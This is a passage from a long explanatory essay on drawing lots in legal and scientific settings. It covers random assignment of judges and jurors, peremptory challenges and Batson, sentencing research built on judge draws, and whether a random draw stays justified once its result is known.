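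Samaha is not convinced, because if the choice of judge often settles the result, the parties would seem to deserve a reason for that choice too. Juries already return verdicts without explanation, and supreme courts turn down cases without saying why. A judge who tosses a coin can also explain that the arguments were equally strong, which may respect the parties more than inventing a reason to prefer one of them.

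But reasons still have a practical use, despite Samaha's reply. They help the losing party show a higher court that the judge misread the law or ignored evidence, whereas a fair coin toss has no such errors to find. This is a good answer when judges would usually agree and appeals correct many of the exceptions, but a weak one for a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami who drew the judge with the 5 per cent grant rate. That judge may give written reasons for refusing asylum, but they will not explain why another judge in the same building grants it to nearly everyone.

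Ramji-Nogales and colleagues therefore recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals, but not quotas for granting asylum. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky also warned against drastic responses to their findings, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

### Slot machine justice

Hasday (2000), in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice*, argues that drawing the three-judge panels of federal appeals courts at random makes winning depend too much on luck and makes the law less predictable, because an unusual panel can set an extreme precedent. He would assign judges according to the parties' preferences, so that each decision is as close as possible to what the court's average panel would decide.

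Suppose that on a court of nine judges, five would rule for a company and four for a worker. The full court would rule for the company, but only 50 of the 84 possible panels of three would. The worker therefore has a 40 per cent chance of winning if the panel is drawn at random. If seven of the nine judges favoured the company, that chance would fall to 8 per cent. So the random draw affects the outcome most when the court is closely divided.

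Letting the parties help choose the judges could remove this luck. The American Arbitration Association, for example, lets the parties cross names off a list of arbitrators and rank the rest. If each side in the invented case rejects the three judges it likes least, the three in the middle remain. Two of them favour the company, so the panel decides as the full court would.

Samaha's second defence is ambiguous in this example because both kinds of panel respect the appointments process. A random panel gives the four judges in the minority some influence, while a middle panel lets the majority win every time. Someone who cares mainly about consistent law should prefer the middle panel, and the draw's equal chances do not answer Hasday's complaint that the result depends on luck.

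Samaha's objections to letting the parties choose are mostly practical. If litigants always reject the judges at the extremes, the three in the middle will hear every case. A court that wants to share the work evenly has to limit the parties' choice. Otherwise, judges who frighten litigants away may be rewarded with less work. Paying judges per case would instead encourage them to attract as many cases as possible. Litigants' wishes may also conflict with the public's needs. A party with a weak case may prefer an incompetent judge and reject the best ones.

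The better-informed side would also have an advantage if judges were not drawn at random. In an asylum case, the government's lawyers may know every judge's record, while an applicant without a lawyer knows none. A random draw prevents the government's lawyers from using that knowledge to get a favourable judge, though the applicant may still be assigned a harsh one.

In a later essay, *The Rank-Order Method for Appellate Subset Selection*, Hasday (2018) recognizes that whoever chooses a panel directly can manipulate the result, and proposes a method meant to prevent both manipulation and unusual panels. But any method that sends particular cases to particular judges makes those judges harder to compare afterwards, so it would sacrifice much of the natural experiment that Samaha values.

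### Using the draw to study sentences

Researchers can use the same experiment to study what sentences do to people, such as whether jail makes defendants more likely to commit another crime. They cannot just compare defendants who were jailed with those who were not, because judges tend to jail people who are already more dangerous. But if a court draws its judges by lot, how dangerous defendants are does not affect whether they get a strict judge or a lenient one.

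In a hypothetical court, a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 defendants by lot. The table groups the defendants by how each judge would decide their cases.

| Who would jail them | Defendants per judge | Reoffend after drawing the strict judge | Reoffend after drawing the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| Only the strict judge | 200 | 60 | 100 |
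| Neither judge | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 500 |

Across both judges, 62 per cent of the people who went to jail reoffend, compared with 34 per cent of those who did not. Jail therefore seems to make people worse. But the strict judge jails 60 per cent of defendants and the lenient judge 40 per cent, and fewer of the strict judge's defendants reoffend. The researchers divide one difference by the other:

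Effect of jail = (46% − 50%) / (60% − 40%) = −0.20

Jail lowers the chance of reoffending from 50 to 30 per cent for the 200 defendants whose sentence depended on the judge. The researchers can calculate this without knowing who those 200 are, but they learn nothing about the effect on defendants whom both judges, or neither, would jail.

The method also requires the judge to affect reoffending only through the decision to jail. Suppose the strict judge also imposes tougher supervision on the 400 people whom neither judge would jail, and 12 fewer of them reoffend. The calculation then gives −0.26, because it counts the effect of the supervision as an effect of jail.

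Another requirement is that the strict judge would jail everyone whom the lenient judge would. This can fail, because a judge may be strict about drugs and lenient about theft. Suppose the generally strict judge jails 250 people whom the other would release, and releases 50 whom the other would jail. If jail lowers reoffending by 20 points in the first group and 40 in the second, the strict judge prevents 50 people from reoffending but lets 20 others reoffend by releasing them. Dividing the net 30 by the 200 extra people in jail gives an estimated reduction of 15 points, which is smaller than the true effect on either group.

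The assignment of judges can also go wrong. Thorley (2019) writes in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments* that researchers often ignore or miss "de-randomizing" events. These include unequal chances of getting a particular judge, changes of judge after the draw, missing outcomes, and assignments that were never random. Thorley surveyed the 30 largest state criminal courts and found that some assign cases at random, some use methods that are as good as random, and others do neither.

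Judges don't always have equal chances of receiving a case. If a semi-retired judge takes only fraud cases, for example, researchers have to compare that judge only with others who could have received the same cases. Changes after the draw are harder to handle. Samaha cites a 1996 count of 19 states that let parties reject the first judge assigned to them. If defendants with good lawyers avoid a strict judge, the defendants who remain may be more likely to reoffend whatever their sentence. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping defendants by the first judge drawn, even if another judge sentenced them.

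Missing outcomes can make a strict judge look more lenient. If a judge would grant asylum to ten of 100 applicants, but 50 of the other 90 withdraw when they learn who will hear their case, the judge will decide only 50 cases and the recorded grant rate will be 20 per cent instead of 10.

Even when judges are assigned perfectly at random, researchers need judges whose jail rates differ a lot. In the invented court, where the rates differ by 20 percentage points, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 11 points. If the rates differed by only 5 points, the standard error would be about 45 points, and the estimate would be useless. Training and appeals that made judges more consistent would help defendants but make this kind of research harder.

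## Drawing juries by lot

In a jury trial, a court may choose both the judge and the jurors by lot. Jurors are ordinary citizens who serve briefly, so lawyers have no record of their past decisions to study. But anyone who could choose the jurors could often determine the verdict, and ancient Athens took elaborate measures to prevent this.

### The Athenian procedure

By the late fourth century BC, Athens drew its jurors on the day of the trial. Aristotle describes the procedure in *Athenian Constitution*. Citizens belonged to ten tribes, and each tribe's jurors were divided into ten sections of about equal size, lettered alpha to kappa. Each man had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his district and his section's letter. On arrival he dropped it into his section's chest. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and the man whose ticket was drawn hung up the others from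 that chest. Athens chose these ticket-hangers by lot because a permanent one might have tampered with the results.

The tickets went into an allotment machine, the *kleroterion*. Surviving machines are stone slabs with columns of slots. Each column held the tickets of one section, so a row across five columns held tickets from five sections. The magistrate then drew a black or white die for each row in turn. White meant that all five men in the row were selected, and black meant that they went home. If 100 men filled 20 rows and the courts needed 40 of them, the magistrate used 8 white dice and 12 black ones, which gave each man a 40 per cent chance of selection. A ticket-hanger could choose the row for a friend's ticket, but he could not know which colour that row would get.

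Each man selected then drew a token with the letter of a court. An attendant gave him a staff in the colour painted over that court's door, so that he could not slip into a different one. Further lots decided which magistrate presided in each court, who watched the water-clock and who counted the votes. Aristotle explains that choosing the timekeeper and vote counters at the last moment kept people from improperly influencing them beforehand.

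The same timing made jurors hard to bribe. Marcondes and colleagues put the pool at 6,000 men and an ordinary court at 501, with up to 2,501 for especially important cases. If all 6,000 turned up, a bribed man had a one in twelve chance of being assigned to the ordinary court where the briber needed him. A litigant who wanted 100 bribed jurors there would have had to pay about 1,200 men, and he could not check how they voted because the ballot was secret.

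### From the list to the jury box

To select a jury, an American court starts with a list of residents. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arizona's list contains registered voters and people with driving licences. A computer draws names from the list, and the court summons the people named. Some are ineligible, for example because they are not citizens, and the court excuses others for whom serving would be a hardship. The people who report for a trial form its panel.

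The judge and the lawyers then question members of the panel. Either side can make a *challenge for cause*, asking the judge to remove someone who cannot be impartial. NAAG's *The Evolving Debate over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges* distinguishes two grounds for removal. In some situations, such as certain relationships between a juror and a party, the law presumes bias whatever the juror actually thinks. Otherwise, the judge must find actual prejudice from the juror's answers. In most courts each side can also make a limited number of *peremptory challenges*, or strikes, to remove people without giving a reason. In an ordinary federal felony trial, the prosecution has six and the defence ten.

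| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Making the list | Officials and legislators |
| Drawing names to summon | Chance |
| Answering the summons, asking to be excused | The people summoned, then the court |
| Drawing names for a courtroom | Chance |
| Challenges for cause | The judge |
| Peremptory challenges | The lawyers |

Each of these choices can make juries less representative than the draw alone would. In Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, 32 per cent of the people in the 2020 census were Hispanic, but fewer than 20 per cent of jurors in 2019 were. Between 60 and 73 per cent of residents identified as white, depending on how one counts people of more than one race. White people made up 76.6 per cent of the panels for criminal trials and 80 per cent of the jurors chosen from them, so the panels differed from the county's population before lawyers struck anyone. Part of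 that difference arises because the census includes children and non-citizens, who cannot serve. Low pay may explain some of the rest, since Arizona paid jurors only $12 a day unless the trial lasted more than five days, and hourly workers may not be able to afford to serve.

### Impartiality and a fair cross-section

Courts draw jurors by lot partly to keep juries impartial. An impartial jury can't be picked by someone with an interest in the verdict. Many American courts once used a "key-man" system, in which prominent citizens suggested suitable jurors. In the South this usually meant white citizens suggesting other white citizens. The Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968 ended the system in federal courts.

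The Act also entitles people to juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to a jury includes a similar requirement for state criminal trials. Both rules apply to the jury pool and don't guarantee that the twelve jurors chosen from it will resemble the community.

A court can achieve either aim without the other. If it draws fairly from a list that leaves out most young people, officials don't choose the jurors, but the pool is not a cross-section. An official who carefully balances the pool by hand may produce a good cross-section, but people have to trust the official.

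Even a fair draw from a perfect list gives a representative jury only on average. If a group is 10 per cent of the pool, each juror has a 0.9 probability of coming from outside it. The probability that a jury of twelve includes no one from the group is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28 per cent.

| Group's share of the pool | No members on a jury of 12 | No members on a jury of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 74% |
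| 10% | 28% | 53% |
| 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 30% | 1% | 12% |

Over 100 trials, a group with 10 per cent of the pool would supply about 120 of the 1,200 jurors, which is its fair share. But a defendant has only one trial, and the average is little help if that jury has no members of the group. An Athenian court of 501 would hardly ever have this problem, because the same group would have between 37 and 63 members in the court about 95 per cent of the time.

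In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone conclude that representation is a weak justification for drawing a jury of twelve by lot, because they think a body ideally needs several hundred members before a draw reliably makes it resemble the population. They consider preventing corruption a stronger reason for using lots in politics generally, and that reason does not depend on jury size.

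### Race and verdicts in Florida

Drawing jurors by lot also lets researchers measure whether a jury's make-up affects its verdicts. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010), a working paper that became a journal article in 2012, compares the pools from which lawyers chose jurors, because the racial mix of these pools varied by chance from day to day. Comparing juries that have black members with juries that don't could mislead, because lawyers decide whom to strike with the particular case in mind.

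One study examined more than 700 felony trials held in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. A typical jury pool had 27 people, six of whom became jurors, and about 40 per cent of the pools had no black members.

| Conviction rate | No black people in the pool | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 81% | 71% |
| White defendants | 66% | 73% |

After adjusting for other differences, Anwar and colleagues estimate that juries from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one black member.

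The 16-point gap alone would not be good evidence of prejudice, because the cases against black defendants may have been stronger on average. But stronger cases cannot easily explain why the gap disappeared, since the strength of the evidence did not determine who was in the pool that day. The comparison could still be misleading if some defendants pleaded guilty after seeing the pool, because their cases would drop out of the data.

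Black jurors' own votes probably do not explain the whole effect. If a court chose six jurors at random from a pool of 27 with one black member, that person would be on the jury only 22 per cent of the time. To close a 16-point average gap, their presence on the jury would have to change the gap by more than 70 points. With two black people in the pool, at least one would be on the jury 40 per cent of the time, and the change would still have to be 40 points. The lawyers may also behave differently. For example, a prosecutor who uses a strike on a black member of the pool has one fewer to use on another person who seems sympathetic to the defendant.

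The study does not show which verdicts were correct. Part of the gap closed because juries convicted white defendants more often, and nobody knows whether those extra convictions were mistakes. The results also come from juries of six in places with few black residents, so they may not apply to juries of twelve or to a city where almost every jury pool has several black members.

### Striking jurors without giving a reason

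Peremptory challenges are controversial because they let lawyers shape a jury that chance would otherwise have chosen. Their defenders reply that a biased person may promise to be fair, which leaves the judge no clear ground to remove that person for cause. They add that a lawyer who knows the case may notice a bias that the judge misses. And if each side removes the people it fears most, together they exclude the most extreme candidates, much as parties to an arbitration do when they cross names off a list of possible arbitrators.

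But lawyers often seem to use race as a guide. McMurdie and colleagues cite a study of death-penalty trials in North Carolina, where prosecutors struck 52.6 per cent of eligible black panel members and 25.7 per cent of the others. In Maricopa County in 2019, prosecutors struck black people at a rate 40 per cent above their share of the panels. Defence lawyers struck black people at a rate 57 per cent below that share and struck white people disproportionately. Even if the two sides' strikes exactly cancelled out and juries had the right mix on average, people would still lose their places because of their race.

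In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from striking jurors because of race. The defence must first present evidence that suggests discrimination. The prosecutor must then offer a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. This procedure is weak because lawyers can nearly always think of a reason. By 2010, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had claimed such discrimination both at trial and on appeal, and none had won a reversal on that ground.

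The Supreme Court returned to the problem in May 2026 in *Pitchford v. Cain*. A Mississippi prosecutor had struck four of the five black potential jurors in a murder trial. *Case Summary* (Denning, 2026) lists his reasons: one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the fourth was, like the defendant, a young, unmarried father. The judge accepted these reasons without letting the defence argue that they were pretexts. The jury had 11 white members and one black member in a county that was 40 per cent black. A random draw from a pool with the county's racial mix would produce at most one black juror only 2 per cent of the time.

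The Court ruled five to four for the defendant, Terry Pitchford, because the trial judge had skipped the last step of the *Batson* procedure. It did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated (MPB, *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*).

### Reforming strikes or abolishing them

Some states no longer require proof that a lawyer intended to discriminate. Since 2018, judges in Washington State have had to refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor". The rule presumes that certain reasons are invalid, including a juror's distrust of the police. Washington's appeals courts reversed one strike between 1995 and 2017, but at least eight in the first few years under the new rule. Critics object that almost anyone *could* see race as a factor in almost any strike, and that judges have to guess jurors' race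 from their names and appearance.

California passed a similar law in 2020, initially for criminal trials. *The new California law on peremptory challenges* (Aarons, 2025) prepared civil lawyers for new rules starting in January 2026. That month, *California retools jury selection law to confront Batson/Wheeler legacy failures* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that lawyers were calling the new law unworkable. In Colorado, prosecutors opposed a proposed rule because it would make it harder to remove jurors of colour who were biased against the police. The state's supreme court considered asking the legislature to abolish strikes altogether, but settled on a weaker version of the rule in 2025 (Colorado Politics, 2025).

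England and Wales abolished peremptory challenges in 1988, and Canada did so in 2019. In January 2022, Arizona became the first American state to abolish them. *The End of Batson?* calls this the most radical change to the American jury in at least 35 years. Arizona's courts now question jurors at greater length, and judges remove anyone they have reasonable grounds to think cannot be fair.

McMurdie and colleagues compared trials in Maricopa County in 2019 and 2022.

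| Measure | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Charges before a jury that ended in conviction | 82% | 79% |
| Potential jurors needed for each juror chosen | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Average days to choose a jury | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The 2019 figures in the last two rows also include trials from 2018, and the 2022 conviction rate includes a few months of 2023. In criminal trials, the drop in the non-white share from panel to jury shrank by about a third. In civil trials it shrank by about a sixth, although the drop in the Hispanic share grew.

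These results are encouraging but weak evidence. Nobody randomly assigned courts to keep or abolish strikes, and the pandemic, new questionnaires and higher pay for jurors also changed the system over the same period. There were too few trials to rule out an increase of about 4 percentage points in the share of juries that could not agree. Paul McMurdie, an appeals judge, had co-written the petition that led Arizona to abolish strikes, so he was assessing a reform he had proposed.

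### Drawing from each group separately

Even without strikes, a random jury of twelve would have a 28 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. A court could prevent this by stratifying the draw, as experimenters often do. It could draw one juror from the group for 80 per cent of juries and two for the other 20 per cent. The average would be 1.2, a tenth of twelve, so everyone in the pool would still have the same chance of serving. The draw would remain impartial because no official would choose any particular person.

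But matching a jury to its community requires someone to decide which groups count. A jury of twelve cannot match the community in race, sex, age, income and religion all at once, just as a small clinical trial cannot balance every trait. The court also has to classify people, and American law sharply restricts doing this by race. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a Detroit plan that removed some non-black people from the jury pool to make its racial mix match the community's.

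Stratifying by place is less controversial. The Athenian machine selected the same number of men from each of its five sections, and Marcondes and colleagues find that many later systems combined lots with quotas for districts, tribes or guilds. The 1968 Act already requires federal courts to draw names for the initial pool from each county roughly in proportion to its population. When the post office cannot deliver a summons, the federal court in Massachusetts sends another to the same postal area.

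Where groups live apart, drawing the jury itself by district could reduce the chance that a group is left out. Suppose a court serves six districts of equal size, and a group with 10 per cent of the population lives entirely in one of them, making up 60 per cent of its residents. If the court draws two jurors from each district, the chance of a jury with no members of the group is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, compared with 28 per cent if it draws all twelve from the whole population. If the group is spread evenly over the districts, the chance stays at 28 per cent.

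Peremptory challenges could easily undo any kind of stratified draw. If the court ensures that a jury has exactly one member of a group, a lawyer can remove that person with a single challenge.

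## Whether a draw still justifies anything once its result is known

Most arguments for drawing lots are *ex ante*, meaning that they justify the draw as it stands before anyone knows its result. They rely, for example, on an average over all possible allocations or on each claimant's equal chance. But people have to live with the decision *ex post*, after the draw has produced a particular allocation, judge or winner. A lawyer who strikes a juror, for instance, has already seen the result of the draw.

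Suppose the doctor in the four-patient trial draws C and D for treatment and gets an estimated benefit of 8. She then finds records showing what each patient would have scored without treatment, so she knows that the estimate is 6 too high. The errors of the six possible allocations still average zero, but that gives her no reason to report a benefit of 8. Similarly, a patient who loses a draw for a kidney had a fair chance of getting one but still has no kidney.

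### Evidence that arrives after the draw

Ghosh retells an extreme case invented by Basu. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants. He plans to weigh Sambo, whose weight has been typical in the past, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician is horrified and insists on a draw in which Sambo has a 99/100 probability of being chosen and each of the others has 1/4,900. A standard unbiased method then estimates the total by dividing the chosen elephant's weight by its probability of being chosen.

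If every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, the true total is 250 tonnes. When Sambo is drawn, the estimate is 5/0.99, or about 5.05 tonnes. When any other elephant is drawn, it is 5 × 4,900, or 24,500 tonnes. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average exactly 250 tonnes, so the method is unbiased, yet every estimate it can produce is absurdly far from the true total.

The philosopher Isaac Levi studied when a known chance should settle what someone believes, a step called *direct inference*. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, explains that someone who knows a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads should be 50 per cent confident of heads if they have no other relevant evidence. Someone who glimpsed the coin after it landed has more evidence and has to use it.

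One of Levi's examples shows the problem with preferring a precise figure to a more relevant one. Ninety per cent of Swedes are Protestants. Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö, where the figure is 85, 91 or 95 per cent, but nobody knows which. A rule proposed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg gives a 90 per cent probability that Petersen is a Protestant, because the national figure is more precise. The rule still gives 90 per cent if the investigator learns that the Malmö figure is either 85 or 95, which makes sense only if those two are equally probable. It also gives 90 per cent if the figure is either 85 or 91, which makes sense only if 91 is five times as probable as 85. Together, these conditions give 85, 91 and 95 weights of 1, 5 and 1, but the weighted average is then 90.7 per cent instead of 90. No prior fits all of Kyburg's answers, so the information about Malmö should take priority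 over the national figure, even though it is vaguer.

Levi's *Direct Inference and Randomization* (1983) discusses Fisher's case for randomizing and mentions continuing resistance to "some of the more excessive claims" made for the practice. A randomized trial raises the same problem as Petersen's religion. The known chances apply to all six allocations as a group, much as the figure of 90 per cent applies to Swedes as a group. After the draw, the doctor can describe the allocation more narrowly, as the one in which she treated C and D.

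Statisticians already use the narrower description in some cases. Lindley points out that when chance determines the size of a sample, statisticians analyse the sample they got and ignore the sizes it could have been. If a coin toss decides whether a trial enrols 100 patients or 400, and it enrols 400, nobody would report a standard error averaged over both sizes. Lindley thinks it is inconsistent to then use a significance test, because the test takes into account results that did not occur.

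However, a doctor can know which patients the draw selected without knowing anything about their health. Knowing who tossed a coin and in which room doesn't change the 1/2 chance of heads if neither makes a difference to the toss. Similarly, "C" and "D" are only labels to a doctor who doesn't know which patient has which score, so after the draw she still expects an average error of zero and an average squared error of 18.7. If she learns only that the patient who would have scored 10 is in the treated group, three allocations remain possible, with errors of 2, 4 and 6, and she should expect the estimate to be 4 too high.

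The total-evidence objection therefore succeeds only when someone can learn something about the outcomes from the result of the draw. Whether anyone can is a judgement that the draw cannot settle. For example, a reviewer who already believes that D is the healthiest patient will distrust the estimate once D is drawn.

The estimate can also be evidence about the size of its own error. Before a trial, a researcher may know that the estimate has a 95 per cent chance of falling within two standard errors of the true effect. Fisher hoped to apply such probabilities to the actual result. After an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1, the true effect would then have a 95 per cent probability of lying between 6 and 10. Seidenfeld explains that this step requires the observed value to be irrelevant to the size of the error. But if doctors know that no drug of this kind can add more than 5 points,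 an estimate of 8 is at least 3 too high.

Levi did leave room for committing to a method in advance. People can adopt a *routine*, such as believing what they see, if they judge it reliable enough when they commit to it. But a routine sometimes produces a belief that contradicts one they already hold, and they then have to give up at least one of the two. By the same reasoning, the doctor was right to draw at random but would be wrong to keep believing in a benefit of 8.

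### Keeping the draw, adjusting the analysis or drawing again

Keeping the draw is easiest to defend when the other causes of the outcome are still unknown. In a letter that Senn quotes, Fisher imagined letting the Devil choose the crop yields of the plots in a field trial. Fisher claimed that the experiment would be unbiased and the test valid if he himself assigned treatments by a suitable random "system". This claim about the system did not imply that every allocation it produced would be good.

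Senn similarly argues that a randomized trial's confidence interval is just as reliable even if 30,000 hidden genetic factors determine how well asthma patients breathe. But this argument is not enough once someone has measured an important factor, which Senn himself would then include in the analysis.

To see how an adjustment works, suppose the doctor took a health reading before the draw, and A to D had readings of 1, 2, 3 and 6. In the treated group, D's reading is 3 higher than C's, and D's score is 6 higher. In the untreated group, B's reading is 1 higher than A's, and B's score is 2 higher. Each unit of the reading therefore goes with 2 points of the score. The treated patients' average reading is 4.5 and the untreated patients' is 1.5, so:

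Adjusted estimate = 8 − 2 × (4.5 − 1.5) = 2

The adjustment removes all of the error here only because the invented scores lie on a straight line. In a real trial, an adjustment would usually remove only part of it.

An analyst who chooses the adjustment after seeing the data can also abuse it. Suppes points out that, unless a cause always produces its effect, someone who has seen the results can group the patients so that the effect disappears. Randomization does not prevent this. Senn's policy leaves less room for abuse, because he adjusts for traits that predict the outcome, whether or not the groups are balanced on them.

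For the same reason, Senn dislikes testing whether the groups differed significantly at the start. If the draw was honest, any difference arose by chance, so there is nothing to test. A commenter on Senn's post says the statistician Vance Berger still finds such tests useful for detecting whether somebody interfered with the draw.

Fisher seems to have preferred to redraw an allocation that looked unbalanced, provided the experiment had not begun. Martinez and Teira cite the statistician William Cochran's testimony for this. Fisher never justified the practice in print.

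The practice is hard to reconcile with his significance test, which compares the result with those of all the allocations that could have occurred. Suppose the doctor would have rejected A and B, or C and D, as too uneven, leaving only four possible allocations. In the earlier example, where she drew B and D and found a difference of 6, the p-value would then be 1/4 instead of 1/3. But an experimenter who rejects allocations on sight may not know which others he would have rejected, in which case he cannot list the possible ones. The test depends on knowing the precise procedure, as EGAP notes, and an experimenter who writes the redraw rule in advance knows it.

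The table compares five policies for the four-patient trial, assuming the doctor has the health readings before she draws. The "less healthy" group is the one with the lower average reading.

| Policy | Average error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever comes up | 0 | 18.7 |
| Redraw if it is A and B, or C and D | 0 | 10 |
| Redraw once if the treated group is less healthy | 2 | 18.7 |
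| Adjust for the reading every time | 0 | 0 |
| Adjust only if the treated group is less healthy | 2 | 9.3 |

The third and fifth policies would make a useless drug appear to add 2 points on average. A doctor who follows either may sincerely believe that she is only correcting bad luck, since the imbalance is real each time she intervenes. The bias arises because she doesn't also correct the imbalances that favor the drug.

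If the doctor wrote down the third policy beforehand, the bias would remain, but readers could allow for it because they would know the probability of each allocation. That probability would be 1/12 for each of the three allocations with a less healthy treated group and 1/4 for each of the other three. If the doctor redrew without telling anyone, readers would assume that each of the six had a probability of 1/6.

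### The child who asks for a second toss

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes the same problem in economics, using the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. Machina expects her to reply that he had his chance.

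If the mother considers only what can still happen, Benjamin is right. Her options are the same as before the first toss, so she should toss again after every result, and nobody would ever get the treat. Critics use examples like this to argue that preferences such as hers are irrational, because she plans to accept the result of the toss but prefers to do something else once she has it. Someone who follows the averaging argument avoids the problem by never preferring the toss, but has to reject Diamond's reason for tossing a coin between equal claims.

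Machina replies that the criticism assumes *consequentialism*, which here means ignoring the past when making a choice. But to the mother, giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is different from giving it without one, so she can consistently want one toss and refuse a second. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), a paper on choice over time, calls this argument "quite compelling".

Most of the debate about such inconsistency has concerned attitudes to risk and to unknown probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, extend it to preferences for fairness. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people value a prospect in its own right, and not only for its possible outcomes, their choices over time do not prove them irrational.

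This defence could excuse almost anything, since anyone who changes a plan could claim to care about the past. The mother's answer is more convincing because she can explain why the first toss matters. It gave the children equal chances, and a second toss at Benjamin's request would make them unequal. If she tosses again only when Benjamin loses, his chance of getting the treat is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. If she announces beforehand that the loser, whoever it is, will get exactly one more toss, each child's chance is still 1/2, so the first toss does no harm but serves no purpose.

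### What the loser is owed

The mother's reply works only if Benjamin really had a chance. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose a draw should get a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the result could easily have gone the other way and that the loser could have won.

In one of Spiekermann's examples, two 50-year-olds have equal claims to something they cannot share. The organizer gives it to the one who had the lower number in a lottery for university places decades earlier. Nobody remembers the numbers, so the two seem to have equal chances. The loser turns out to have had a very high number, which sent him to study in Groningen. With a low number, he would have lived in a different city, made different friends and become quite a different person. Telling him that he could easily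 have won is therefore unconvincing. If the organizer had tossed a coin instead, the slightest change in the toss would have made the same man win.

Philosophers who judge a policy by the strongest complaint any individual could make against it disagree about whether to consider complaints before or after the result. Spiekermann thinks people's prospects beforehand can help justify a lottery, but that a justification given afterwards expresses respect for the person who has to live with the loss. Henning objects that a lost chance is no consolation. Spiekermann avoids this objection because he offers the loser a reason and does not count the chance as a benefit.

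The reason is good only if somebody had to lose. Spiekermann's lotteries are for indivisible goods that are too scarce for everyone with a claim to receive one. But a court could have granted asylum to both one applicant and the next, so telling an asylum seeker who drew a strict judge that they could easily have drawn a lenient one would restate the complaint instead of answering it. Good judges are scarce, so the draw can justify the choice of judge, but refusing asylum needs its own justification.

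### Why a litigant cannot ask for another judge

In American federal courts, a litigant who simply expects to lose before a particular judge has no right to a new draw, but can seek the judge's disqualification for certain causes. Section 455 of title 28 of the United States Code requires judges to step aside if someone could reasonably question their impartiality, if they own shares in one of the parties, or if a close relative is a lawyer in the case. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings alone are almost never sufficient grounds for disqualification.

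A judge who owns shares in the defendant should never have been in the draw for that case, but the clerk may not have known about the shares. Drawing again corrects that mistake about eligibility. But the court knew that its judges had different views when it put them all in the draw, and chose to ignore those differences. If the litigant could then reject a judge for having the wrong views, the differences would influence the choice after all. Likewise, if Abigail turns out to be allergic to the treat, her mother can give it to Benjamin without accepting his argument for a second toss.

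Freedom to redraw after seeing the result restores the discretion that the draw was meant to remove. This is true for the doctor who corrects only bad luck, the mother who gives only Benjamin a second toss and the litigant who wants a different judge. Setting the redraw rule in advance is not always enough to fix this. The doctor's one-sided rule biases the estimate even if she publishes the rule, and a rule fixed in advance can still let someone with a stake in the result decide when to use it.

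Some states let a party reject the first judge drawn without giving a reason. Suppose three of a court's ten judges favour the plaintiff and seven favour the defendant. A single draw gives the plaintiff a 30 per cent chance of a favourable judge. If the plaintiff can reject one judge and the clerk draws again from the other nine, the chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/9, or 53 per cent. If the defendant can also reject one, the plaintiff's chance falls to 18 per cent, because any replacement is more likely to favour the defendant.

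A redraw rule keeps discretion out only if people with an interest in the result cannot control when the rule applies. Requiring a stated cause usually prevents such control, but a litigant who dislikes the judge might create a cause for disqualification by hiring the judge's brother as a lawyer. The court can keep the original draw in place by refusing to let the brother join the case.
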